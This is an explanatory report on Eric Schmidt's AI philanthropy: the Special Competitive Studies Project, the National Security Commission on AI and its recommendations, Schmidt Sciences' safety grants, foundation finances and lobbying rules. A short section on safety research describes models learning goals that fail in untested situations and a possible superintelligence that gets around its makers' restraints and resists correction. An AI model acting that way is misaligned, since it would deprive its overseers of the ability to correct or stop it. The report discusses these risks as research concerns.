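# The Special Competitive Studies Project and competition-first AI philanthropy

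## Eric Schmidt and his two kinds of AI giving

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a policy organization in Arlington, Virginia. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, launched it in October 2021, chairs it and funds it through a family foundation. Its staff write recommendations for the US government on how to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Schmidt and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, also fund research on how AI systems fail and how to keep them from doing harm, through a separate organization called Schmidt Sciences.

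### Career, fortune and philanthropy

Schmidt is a computer scientist by training. He held senior jobs at the technology companies Sun Microsystems and Novell before joining Google in 2001, when it was still a startup. He was Google's chief executive for ten years, then stayed on in other roles. According to *About Eric*, on his website, he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's holding company, from 2015 to 2018 and its technical advisor from 2018 to 2020. He now runs Relativity Space, a rocket company.

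While he was running Google, Schmidt joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He was at Alphabet by 2016, when Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, asked him to join the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on technology. Schmidt chaired the board for its first four years, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eric Schmidt*. From 2018 to 2021 he also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary body that Congress had ordered. *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, the biography that accompanied his testimony to a House committee in April 2025, mentions both the board and the Commission. So for most of his time advising the government on AI, he also held a position at one of the largest AI developers.

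Forbes estimated Schmidt's wealth at $39.2 billion on July 31, 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a profile by an advocacy group critical of him. Bloomberg's wealth index put it at $57.5 billion in October, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Bloomberg's figure excludes his stake of about 1% in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*, valued the stake at $20 billion by assuming that the company would go public at $2 trillion. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. At that price, a 1% stake is worth nearly $13 billion. The size of Schmidt's stake comes from anonymous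 sources, and it is unclear whether he has sold any of it.

The Schmidts' philanthropy is older than their interest in AI policy. They started the Schmidt Family Foundation in 2006 to work on renewable energy, food systems, oceans and human rights, according to *Our Team*, a page from Rise, another program they co-founded. They also set up the Schmidt Ocean Institute, which lets scientists use a research ship for free if they make their findings public.

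### A policy organization and a research program

SCSP exists to change what the US government does. Its founding announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), promises recommendations to "strengthen America's long-term global competitiveness" as AI reshapes security, the economy and society. SCSP was inspired by a Cold War project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led, and Kissinger contributed a statement of support. In the announcement, Schmidt wrote that his work on the Defense Innovation Board and the Commission had convinced him the country "needs to think, organize and compete in significantly new ways." The first board included three former senior defense and national security officials and a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP is privately funded, but Schmidt chairs it, as he chaired the Commission.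 Ylli Bajraktari, the chief executive, had been the Commission's executive director and brought many colleagues with him. SCSP's team page describes the careers of 24 people besides Schmidt, 15 of whom had worked for the Commission.

The other kind of giving pays for AI safety science, research on measuring, predicting and preventing harmful behavior by AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the first round of these grants in February 2025. The $10 million went to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, for technical methods of testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers hold quite different views of AI and include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who made his name with the skeptical "AI Snake Oil." In the announcement,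 Schmidt said that AI systems might come to act "in ways that contradict human values and interests," and that this risk "is not inevitable." A 2026 call offered larger awards, with an upper tier of $1 million to $5 million or more, according to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Technion, an Israeli university.

### The organizations in order of founding

- **2014:** The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt Fund), the couple's private foundation. The year comes from a commercial profile, Altss' *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, and is less certain than the other dates.
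- **2017:** Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative that backs talented people early in their work.
- **2018 to 2021:** The Commission, the only government body on the list.
- **October 2021:** SCSP.
- **2024:** Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt Sciences describes as having grown out of the science work at Schmidt Futures.

Schmidt Sciences is a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*. SCSP's legal parent is less clear. The footer of its launch announcement, which has a 2022 copyright date, calls SCSP a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund," apparently a short name for the same parent. A May 2026 directory entry, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, lists the Schmidt Fund as the funder but places SCSP under the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation. The directory is a weak source, but the legal arrangement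 may have changed over the years, so any claim about it needs a date.

A private foundation is a US charity funded mainly by one source, such as a family. It must publish its accounts, so outsiders can see roughly what the Schmidts spend. It also may not lobby, which is awkward for an organization whose purpose is to advise the government.

### Chips, models and the contest with China

Arguments about who is ahead in AI usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from last year may be unremarkable today, so people measure a country's lead in months. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months at a Harvard discussion in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Bajraktari, who spoke alongside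 him, agreed that the United States was in front but called the race increasingly "neck and neck."

Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, and Sullivan attributed most of the American lead to having access to them. Washington tries to preserve that lead with export controls, which limit sales of technology to other countries. By Sullivan's figures, China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but smuggling and the remote use of chips elsewhere bring its effective share closer to 40%. If he is even roughly right, enforcing the controls matters about as much as setting them.

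Americans discussing how China keeps pace in AI often bring up open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country, in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Once people have copies of an open-weight model, neither its developer nor a government can recall them.

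Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It gives a developer some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the word becomes an accusation when a company distills a rival's model without permission. Bajraktari made that accusation at Harvard, saying that Chinese companies "steal it, distill it, or take the IP," then build the technology at home and sell it cheaply around the world. He said this had already happened with 5G networks, drones and solar panels.

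### What the safety researchers worry about

AI safety science covers ordinary harms, such as a model's mistakes or its use by criminals, as well as harms a model might cause of its own accord. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asks researchers to explain why frontier models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, even after safety training. It calls this problem misalignment. A model can behave well in every test its developer runs and then badly in a situation nobody tested.

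The extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worry is greatest with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, because it might get around its makers' restraints. Politicians use the term "superintelligence" more loosely. Liu and Widder point out in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that the White House has applied it to AI in general in its talks with China. A 2026 policy document that mentions superintelligence may therefore not be using the term in its specific sense.

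### Competition-first philanthropy

Competition-first philanthropy is giving whose main stated aim is for one country to lead in AI. SCSP fits this definition by its own description. Its online profile, *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, gives its goal as making sure that America can "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030," and calls those years the critical window. Schmidt Sciences does not fit, because its stated purpose is to advance science for "positive global impact," with no mention of any country coming first.

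The label describes an organization's stated purpose. It leaves open whether that purpose is good and whether there is a race in the sense SCSP believes. Liu and Widder doubt that there is. They compare the alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese model that startled Washington in January 2025, with the alarm over the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957, and argue that fixating on who is winning keeps people from asking more basic questions. An organization can also put competition first and still care about safety. Someone could believe that AI will be safer if the United States builds the strongest systems first, and fund American leadership for that reason.

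That possibility is one reason it is hard to tell whether the Schmidts' two kinds of giving support, undercut or have no effect on each other. Support would be visible. For instance, SCSP might press the government to fund safety testing, or urge agencies to adopt methods that Schmidt Sciences' grantees had developed. Undercutting would be harder to see, because the damage would mostly be lost time. If SCSP helped defeat a rule that would have delayed a risky model, safety researchers would have fewer months to study it. The two may also have little to do with each other, since a science funder and a policy group can share a donor without following each other's work.

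Sullivan wants the United States to keep its lead. But at Harvard, alongside SCSP's chief executive, Bajraktari, he said the most important race may be the one to avoid a "race to the bottom," in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the steps safety requires. Bajraktari urged the United States that evening to be more "aggressive" in building a common set of technologies with its allies. The two positions are compatible if a country can be careful and still stay ahead, but it is unclear how much care a six-month lead allows.

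## What the National Security Commission on AI did and recommended

SCSP's leaders had already made their case to the government as the Commission's chair and executive director. Congress created the Commission in the annual defense act of August 2018 and asked it to recommend how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defense. The assignment presupposed that faster progress was desirable. Congress did ask the Commission to cover military risks and ethics, according to the *Preface* to its final report, but alongside competitiveness, technological advantage, research investment and training.

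### Fifteen members

The secretary of defense chose two of the Commission's 15 members and the secretary of commerce chose one, according to *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit over the Commission's records. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees chose the other 12. Congress paid for the work with $10 million from the Pentagon's budget.

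The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the advocacy group that brought the lawsuit, lists the members' jobs as of December 2019. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business, and Schmidt was still a technical advisor to Alphabet. These five, a third of the members, knew the technology well, and their companies would probably gain from much of the spending they later proposed.

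Most of the other commissioners were former officials, research directors or investors. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense. Inside Defense reported that Senator Mark Warner withdrew his nomination of a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, and chose Chris Darby instead. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the US intelligence agencies.

### From briefings to a 756-page report

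The full Commission met only five times between March 2019 and January 2020, so much of the work must have fallen to its staff and working groups. Bajraktari wrote in the Commission's *Letter from the Executive Director* that government departments lent it civilian and military personnel. The Commission had four working groups and three special projects, one of them on responsible and ethical use. It received more than 100 briefings in its first year.

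Congress required an initial report within 180 days and an interim report by August 2019. Both came late, but the Commission then published more often than required. It issued a second interim report, quarterly memos, and a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. In its *First Quarter Recommendations*, from March 2020, the Commission argued that holding its ideas back for another year "will not serve the national interest." Publishing often also meant that proposals could be ready in time for the next defense act, which Congress passes every year.

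Later in 2020 the commission's members unanimously approved another 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. That September, four members presented the interim work at a House hearing. The lawmaker chairing it described the commission as "created by this committee," according to the hearing transcript.

In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020), which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, and two other groups sent the Commission a comment urging it to look at less traditional security threats, including infectious disease. The final report called for biosecurity to become "a top-tier priority." It is unclear whether the comment influenced this recommendation, since the Commission had been publishing on infectious disease since the start of the pandemic.

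The members approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It is 756 pages long, according to *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a page on The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. Its 16 chapters come with "Blueprints for Action," which include draft executive orders and draft laws that legislators could introduce as written.

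### China and the price of staying ahead

The executive summary of the Commission's *Final Report* said that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since World War II. It said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The report also described China as already "an AI peer" in some respects (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). It predicted that whoever moved first would gain large advantages, because advances in AI build on one another.

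The forecast runs to 2031 and depends on trends, so it is hard to say yet whether it is right. Sullivan's estimate of a six-month American lead is consistent with either China catching up or the United States staying ahead.

The Commission gave dollar figures for most of its proposals. The table below lists some of the main proposals, taken from the Commission's *Funding Recommendation Table*. Years are fiscal years.

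| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI research outside defense | $2 billion in 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Defense AI research | $8 billion a year |
| National Technology Foundation, a new agency | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
| Grants for chip manufacturing | $15 billion in total |
| Chip research and packaging | $19 billion over 2022 to 2026 |
| A new National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
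| US Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |
| Responsible-AI officials in security agencies | $21.5 million a year |
| Independent testing centers | $1.2 million a year |

Some of these overlap. The National Technology Foundation, for example, would have distributed part of the money for non-defense research.

The chip money was meant to keep the United States at least two generations of manufacturing technology ahead of China in the most advanced chips. The United States had long led the industry but had come to rely almost entirely on foreign factories for its best chips. The Commission wanted to rebuild production at home and to hold China back by coordinating with allies on export controls for the machines that make advanced chips.

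The Commission recommended graduate fellowships in AI-related fields and easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants. The Digital Service Academy would train technologists for government, where the Commission saw the shortage of experts as the biggest obstacle to adopting AI. The Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, would combine security, economic and scientific policy in a single strategy.

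The Commission set a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon to have common digital infrastructure, a workforce comfortable with digital tools, faster purchasing and a "state of military AI readiness." It left the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for readiness, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

### Safety as a condition of use

The Commission's chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* is about how far people should trust AI. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard and means that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for relying on it need to be. The Commission first argues that if AI systems routinely fail or behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them," and neither Congress nor the public will support them.

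Much of the technical advice would have been familiar to safety researchers. The Commission warned that AI systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence and that those edges are hard to predict. It thought agencies' tests for older systems could not provide enough assurance, and called for "an entirely new type" of testing. Agencies would test systems continuously, stress-test them aggressively and monitor them in operation. The Commission also wanted more research on robustness and on interpretability, which helps people see how a system arrives at its output.

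But the reason people want safety affects what they do when it conflicts with other goals. The Commission told officials to ask "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" in a given situation. That is a sensible question about a system that might misidentify a target, and most of the chapter's examples are of that kind: false positives, false negatives, bias and vulnerability to attack. Loss of control is a different problem, because a system could be very reliable at its task and still resist correction. An agency that asked only whether such a system worked might be glad to use it.

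The sums for safety look tiny next to the rest. The $21.5 million for responsible-AI officials is less than a thousandth of the $32 billion research target. This comparison somewhat understates the safety funding, because research on robustness would have come out of the larger budgets, and the funding table has no separate figure for it.

The Commission took a similar approach to weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It judged that well-designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use. It thought the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this and saw little evidence that rivals had equivalent procedures.

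The Commission nonetheless opposed a global ban. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports its argument that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of such weapons in future conflicts. The Commission also believed that no one yet had the technical means to verify compliance. It recommended research on verification, but wanted Washington to warn allies that joining a ban could make it harder for their forces to work with America's. Many human rights and arms control advocates disagreed, arguing that no one can trust a fully autonomous weapon to obey the law.

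The Commission took a firmer position on nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. The Commission admitted that nobody could verify these promises either, but thought they would help anyway. A country that believes its rivals are keeping humans in charge has less reason to automate its own arsenal.

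One could make much the same argument for a ban on autonomous weapons. The difference seems to be that a treaty banning them would have required the United States to give up something the Commission wanted. The nuclear pledge would have required no concession, because existing policy already required the president's explicit authorization for nuclear use.

The Commission also proposed talks with Russia and China about how AI might destabilize a crisis. The United States could use an existing security dialogue with Russia, but it had none with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade. American officials would stress the need for rigorous testing and explain how unsafe systems could accidentally escalate a conflict. This safety proposal involves cooperating with China, while the rest of the report is about beating it.

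Part of this recommendation was fulfilled on November 16, 2024, when the American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). The Commission deserves only limited credit. France, Britain and the United States had already submitted a similar document during a 2022 review of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and the 2024 statement covers only nuclear weapons.

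### What became law

Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had worked together to establish the Commission. They were the senior members of the House subcommittee on military technology, and they helped move some of the Commission's early recommendations into the 2021 defense act, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. For the 2022 act they offered 11 more amendments based on the Commission's work, and the committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Langevin's announcement on Vote Smart. The full House and the Senate still had to agree on the final text.

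Section 247 of the 2022 act is the clearest case of the Commission's influence, because Congress named the Commission in it. The section requires the secretary of defense to report whether the Pentagon intends to implement each recommendation the Commission made to it, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The reports must also cover what the Pentagon is doing about the recommendations and how much it is spending, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section does not require the Pentagon to adopt the recommendations.

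It is harder to assign credit for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. Congress set up a 12-member task force to study the idea and propose a roadmap, according to the legal text on GovInfo. The Commission supported the plan and later asked for $30 million to carry out the roadmap. But Heinrich and Senator Rob Portman had introduced a bill for such a task force in June 2020, and researchers at Stanford were campaigning for a national research cloud around the same time.

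On chip manufacturing, too, the Commission strengthened the case for an effort that others had started. Members of Congress had introduced bills for this kind of support in June 2020, nine months before the final report. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, more than twice the $15 billion in the Commission's table.

The government fell far short of the Commission's largest recommendation, which was to increase funding for non-defense AI research. It spent about $3.3 billion on this research in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The Commission's target for that year was $16 billion, about five times as much. According to the Atlantic Council, federal AI research funding had stayed at around $3.3 billion for four years, despite attempts to raise it through laws such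 as the CHIPS and Science Act.

CSIS argues that the public money was still needed, even though private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Companies concentrate on late-stage research and products, it says, and have less reason to pay for work with little short-term return, such as interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. If CSIS is right, the failure hurt safety research as well as competitiveness.

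Congress also declined to create the National Technology Foundation. Instead, the 2022 act wrote into law a new technology directorate at the existing National Science Foundation. Judging by this record, the Commission had the most success with proposals that cost little or already had sponsors.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The Commission held five full meetings through January 2020, all closed to the public. EPIC requested records from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the Commission in September, then sued later that month.

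The government first argued that the Commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records, because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in December 2019. Congress had established the Commission "in the executive branch," and the records law covers any establishment in that branch. Congress had also explicitly exempted a different commission, on cybersecurity, in the same defense act, which suggested that it would have exempted this one too if it had intended to.

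After that defeat, the lawyers argued that if the Commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which by law must hold open meetings. McFadden rejected that argument too, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the Commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look backward by producing old records on request and forward by announcing its meetings and opening them to the public.

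The government's fallback argument was that the members were permanent part-time federal employees. The open-meetings law does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that the members were neither permanent nor part-time, because the Commission was temporary and they had day jobs and met irregularly. EPIC won on the main point, though he dismissed several of its claims for lack of jurisdiction.

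The Commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The final vote came a little over seven months later. By July the Commission had already published its first interim report and its March recommendations, so the public had missed most of the discussions that set the strategy's direction.

The Commission defended its record by writing that it had been "committed to transparency." It cited five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released in response to records requests and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is a fair amount of disclosure for a temporary body, but the Commission attributed the public sessions to its status as a federal advisory committee, a status the government had disputed in court until it lost.

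EPIC criticized the Commission's final report as well as its process. It acknowledged that the report recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to propose legal restrictions, but objected that the Commission had proposed no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact and had left others to propose them.

The released records include a report on Chinese surveillance that calls its consequences "draconian" but also describes mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. A staff document like this is weak evidence of what the members believed. Later batches contain emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. They also show that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

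## Who pays for SCSP and who stands to gain

The Commission closed on October 1, 2021, seven months after delivering its final report. Schmidt announced SCSP on October 5. He already had a chief executive and a board that included the Commission's vice chair, Robert Work, so he presumably began planning SCSP before the Commission closed.

When the group became private, it was no longer subject to the public records and open meetings laws that EPIC had used against the Commission in court. Outsiders can see only its annual tax return and whatever else SCSP chooses to publish.

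### The people who moved

Twelve of the 44 staff members profiled in SCSP's *Who We Are* had worked for the Commission, and they hold many of the jobs that keep the organization running. Michael Gable, the Commission's chief of staff, is SCSP's chief operating officer. The Commission's general counsel is SCSP's legal director, its head of communications does the same job at SCSP, and two of its directors of legislative affairs are senior directors of government affairs.

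Four of the 44 work in government affairs, four on defense and three on intelligence. Nobody's title mentions AI safety. An older version of the page listed at least two associate directors for governance. One now works on defense and the other is no longer listed. Rama Elluru, who covers governance and intellectual property, is now the only person with "governance" in her title. But titles are only a rough guide to people's work, and Elluru worked on responsible AI at the Commission.

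### The Rockefeller model

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation, paid for the Special Studies Project, the Rockefeller and Kissinger effort that SCSP took as its model. The project's panels of prominent people from business, universities and government studied defense, foreign policy, the economy and other subjects. SCSP also organized its work into panels, one each on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms.

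The Rockefeller panel on defense published its report in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for much more military spending. The report drew a large audience because of its timing. In SCSP's launch announcement, Kissinger said the country was "at a similar historical moment today."

Kissinger may not have intended it, but his comparison also shows that a group of eminent people can share a mistaken view of who is winning. Many Americans in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, when the United States was actually ahead. That doesn't mean SCSP is wrong about China.

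The Rockefeller project lasted a few years and published its collected reports as *Prospect for America* in 1961. SCSP is already in its sixth year.

### What the tax returns show

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022), the return that private foundations file, lists SCSP among the programs the fund ran itself in 2021. The fund reported spending $2,046,073 on SCSP. Only one of these programs cost more: Rise, which supports talented teenagers, at $10.4 million. SCSP was less than three months old at the end of 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to a normal year.

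The best available figure for a full year is $13.4 million, probably for 2022. It comes from Granted AI, a commercial site for grant seekers, which doesn't give a year, but the program descriptions around the number match those that Intellispect, another commercial site, takes from the foundation's 2022 filing. Granted AI is a sloppy source that gives the foundation's median grant as $174,000 in one place and $50,000 in another.

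The foundation's other accounts make a jump of that size believable. Between 2021 and 2022, its spending on non-officer salaries rose from $1.3 million to $8.7 million, and its spending on travel, conferences and meetings rose from about $184,000 to $8.6 million. SCSP held a large technology summit in September 2022, though other programs were growing too.

The table shows totals for the whole foundation, taken from *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* in the news organization ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns. ProPublica's summaries have no separate line for SCSP.

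| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $359 million | $60 million | $1.72 billion |
| 2022 | $23 million | $160 million | $1.12 billion |
| 2023 | $234 million | $255 million | $1.40 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | $316 million | $1.59 billion |

If the $13.4 million figure is right, SCSP accounted for about 8% of the foundation's charitable disbursements in 2022. That share is not a reliable guide to later years, because total disbursements nearly doubled by 2024 and the Schmidts launched Schmidt Sciences that year.

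The foundation can easily afford SCSP. Its charitable disbursements in 2024 were nearly five times the legal minimum, which Granted AI puts at $66.7 million. It also received about $870 million in contributions over the four years in the table. Donations to it are tax deductible, so the public may be paying for part of SCSP through lost tax revenue. The amount depends on the Schmidts' taxes, which are private.

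Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a profile on a fundraising site, shows a filing for 2025. The filing's totals and largest grants are the same as those for 2024, so it is almost certainly the 2024 return labeled with the year the foundation filed it. The latest return in ProPublica's database covers 2024. The foundation filed its 2021 return in mid-November of the following year, and on that schedule it would have filed its 2025 return only a few weeks ago.

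### One parent for both kinds of giving

SCSP and Schmidt Sciences had the same legal parent in 2024, as far as the tax records show. Schmidt Sciences describes itself as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund, and SCSP described itself similarly at its launch. ProPublica's copy of the foundation's 2024 pay list includes the leaders of both. Stuart Feldman, president of Schmidt Sciences, earned $683,667, and Gable, whose title was executive vice president of SCSP, earned $418,971.

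Eric and Wendy Schmidt were the only directors on that list. A third director, Eric Braverman, had left the board in August 2023. So the couple had formal authority over both the group that wants America to win the AI race and the one that pays scientists to study how AI goes wrong.

The Schmidt Fund paid Bajraktari $579,500 in 2022 and $341,718 in 2023, when it listed him as SCSP's chief executive only through May. In 2024 it listed him again with the same title but no pay. Another organization may have been paying him by then, possibly the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation, which the May 2026 directory entry lists as SCSP's parent. An operating foundation mostly runs its own programs instead of making grants, and the Schmidt Fund did not claim to be one in 2021. SCSP may have moved to the operating foundation in whole or in part, but the Schmidt Fund was still paying Gable in 2024.

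Programs and people move among the Schmidts' organizations. In 2021 the Schmidt Fund reported spending $1.3 million on the International Strategy Forum, a fellowship for young people in foreign policy and technology, as a program separate from SCSP. SCSP now runs the fellowship, which complicates comparisons of its budget over time because some of the growth may come from work the foundation was already paying for. David Goodstone, a foreign policy director at SCSP, previously led executive communications at Schmidt Sciences and Schmidt Futures.

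None of this means that the policy staff and the science staff plan their work together. The Schmidts could tell them to, but the tax returns don't show whether the two staffs coordinate.

### Is Schmidt still the chair?

Schmidt is probably still SCSP's chair. The older version of its staff page names him as chair and Bajraktari as chief executive, while the text of the newer version names neither. This is weak evidence that Schmidt has left, because Bajraktari was still chief executive when he spoke at Harvard in October 2026. The newer page also doesn't name a successor to Schmidt.

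Schmidt's title as chair matters less than it would at most think tanks. An independent board can overrule or remove a chair it disagrees with. But through at least 2024, Schmidt was also president and a director of the foundation that paid SCSP's staff, so he could have given up the chair and kept most of his power over the organization.

### What the lobbying ban allows

Congress taxes private foundations on money they spend trying to influence legislation. The tax starts at 20% of the amount and rises to 100% if the foundation doesn't correct the violation. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe tax too. The tax effectively bans private foundations from lobbying, while public charities, such as most universities, may do a limited amount.

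The ban covers only lobbying as this part of the law defines it, which means giving legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation, or urging the public to press them about it. Advice to the president, the Pentagon or a regulator about their own decisions generally doesn't count. For example, Congress has mostly left the details of export controls to the executive branch, so SCSP can advise the Commerce Department on exactly which chips to restrict. It can also give a congressional committee technical advice on a bill if the committee asks for it in writing.

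The most useful exception for SCSP to discuss legislation without an invitation is the one for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research." It allows a foundation to come down for or against a bill, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The foundation can't distribute the work only to people on one side of the issue or directly encourage readers to contact their representatives about the bill. "Nonpartisan" in tax law has little to do with political parties, so having a bipartisan board, as SCSP does, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

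So SCSP could publish a report that examines a research funding bill, gives the main arguments against it and concludes that Congress should pass it. If its staff then visited a senator just to ask for a yes vote, that would probably be lobbying. Because Congress had asked for the Commission's recommendations, the Commission could hand over draft laws ready to introduce without worrying about this distinction.

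In its 2021 return, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation answered "No" to two questions about whether it had tried to influence legislation. An officer or trustee has to sign the return under penalty of perjury, so the answer carries some weight. But SCSP had barely started by the end of that year, and the answer depends on how the foundation's lawyers read the exceptions. The foundation could have answered "No" whether SCSP's staff had never discussed a bill with Congress or had discussed many in permitted ways.

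SCSP employs people who know Congress. Besides the Commission's two former directors of legislative affairs, its government affairs team includes Natalie Nicolas, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Ananmay Agarwal, on the defense team, came from a defense lobbying firm, where he specialized in how Congress authorizes and funds programs. Hiring them is legal and sensible for an organization that wants officials to read its reports. It also means that much of SCSP's compliance with the ban depends on what its staff say in private meetings, which a tax return doesn't record.

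### Corporate partners and advisers

SCSP also works with companies that have a large stake in AI policy. On October 27, 2025, SCSP and Nvidia announced a "Task Force on AI and the Future of Work," which they said would strengthen American leadership in AI. They called it a collaboration, which leaves open whether Nvidia pays for any of it.

Under the export controls, Nvidia can sell China only some of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called the controls a failure in May 2025. Nvidia's interests here conflict with an important part of the strategy Schmidt and Bajraktari have promoted since the Commission. Nvidia and SCSP have more in common on AI in the workplace, because Nvidia sells more chips if employers adopt AI quickly, and SCSP thinks such adoption will make the country stronger.

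The task force alone doesn't show that Nvidia has bought influence over SCSP's views on chips. A better test would be whether SCSP softens its position on export controls while the two work together. The partnership could still affect SCSP's work on jobs, because a task force with Nvidia as a partner might be slow to say so if AI turned out to be bad for many workers.

Defense contractors also have an interest in SCSP's work. Caroline Haskins reported in The Guardian that Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military and intelligence agencies, was the lead sponsor of SCSP's first AI expo, held in Washington in May 2024. Such an event gives contractors access to the officials who buy their products and lets SCSP bring the two groups together.

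Some of SCSP's other partners are research organizations with no obvious product to sell. SCSP ran war games about Taiwan with the RAND Corporation and wrote a framework for identifying high-stakes uses of AI with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. It also gave the Australian Strategic Policy Institute a grant for a project that tracks which countries lead in critical technologies. The grant is relevant when SCSP or anyone else cites the tracker as evidence about the race with China, although it doesn't make the data wrong.

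SCSP's list of current and former expert advisers is long and well connected. At least five had been members of the Commission, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore, formerly of Google. The list also includes James Langevin, the former congressman who helped create the Commission, and prominent technology investors such as Ben Horowitz of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

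These advisers know the industry and the government far better than most people. Many would also gain financially if Washington took SCSP's advice to invest more in American technology. SCSP's staff page lists their names but not their investments.

### Schmidt's investments

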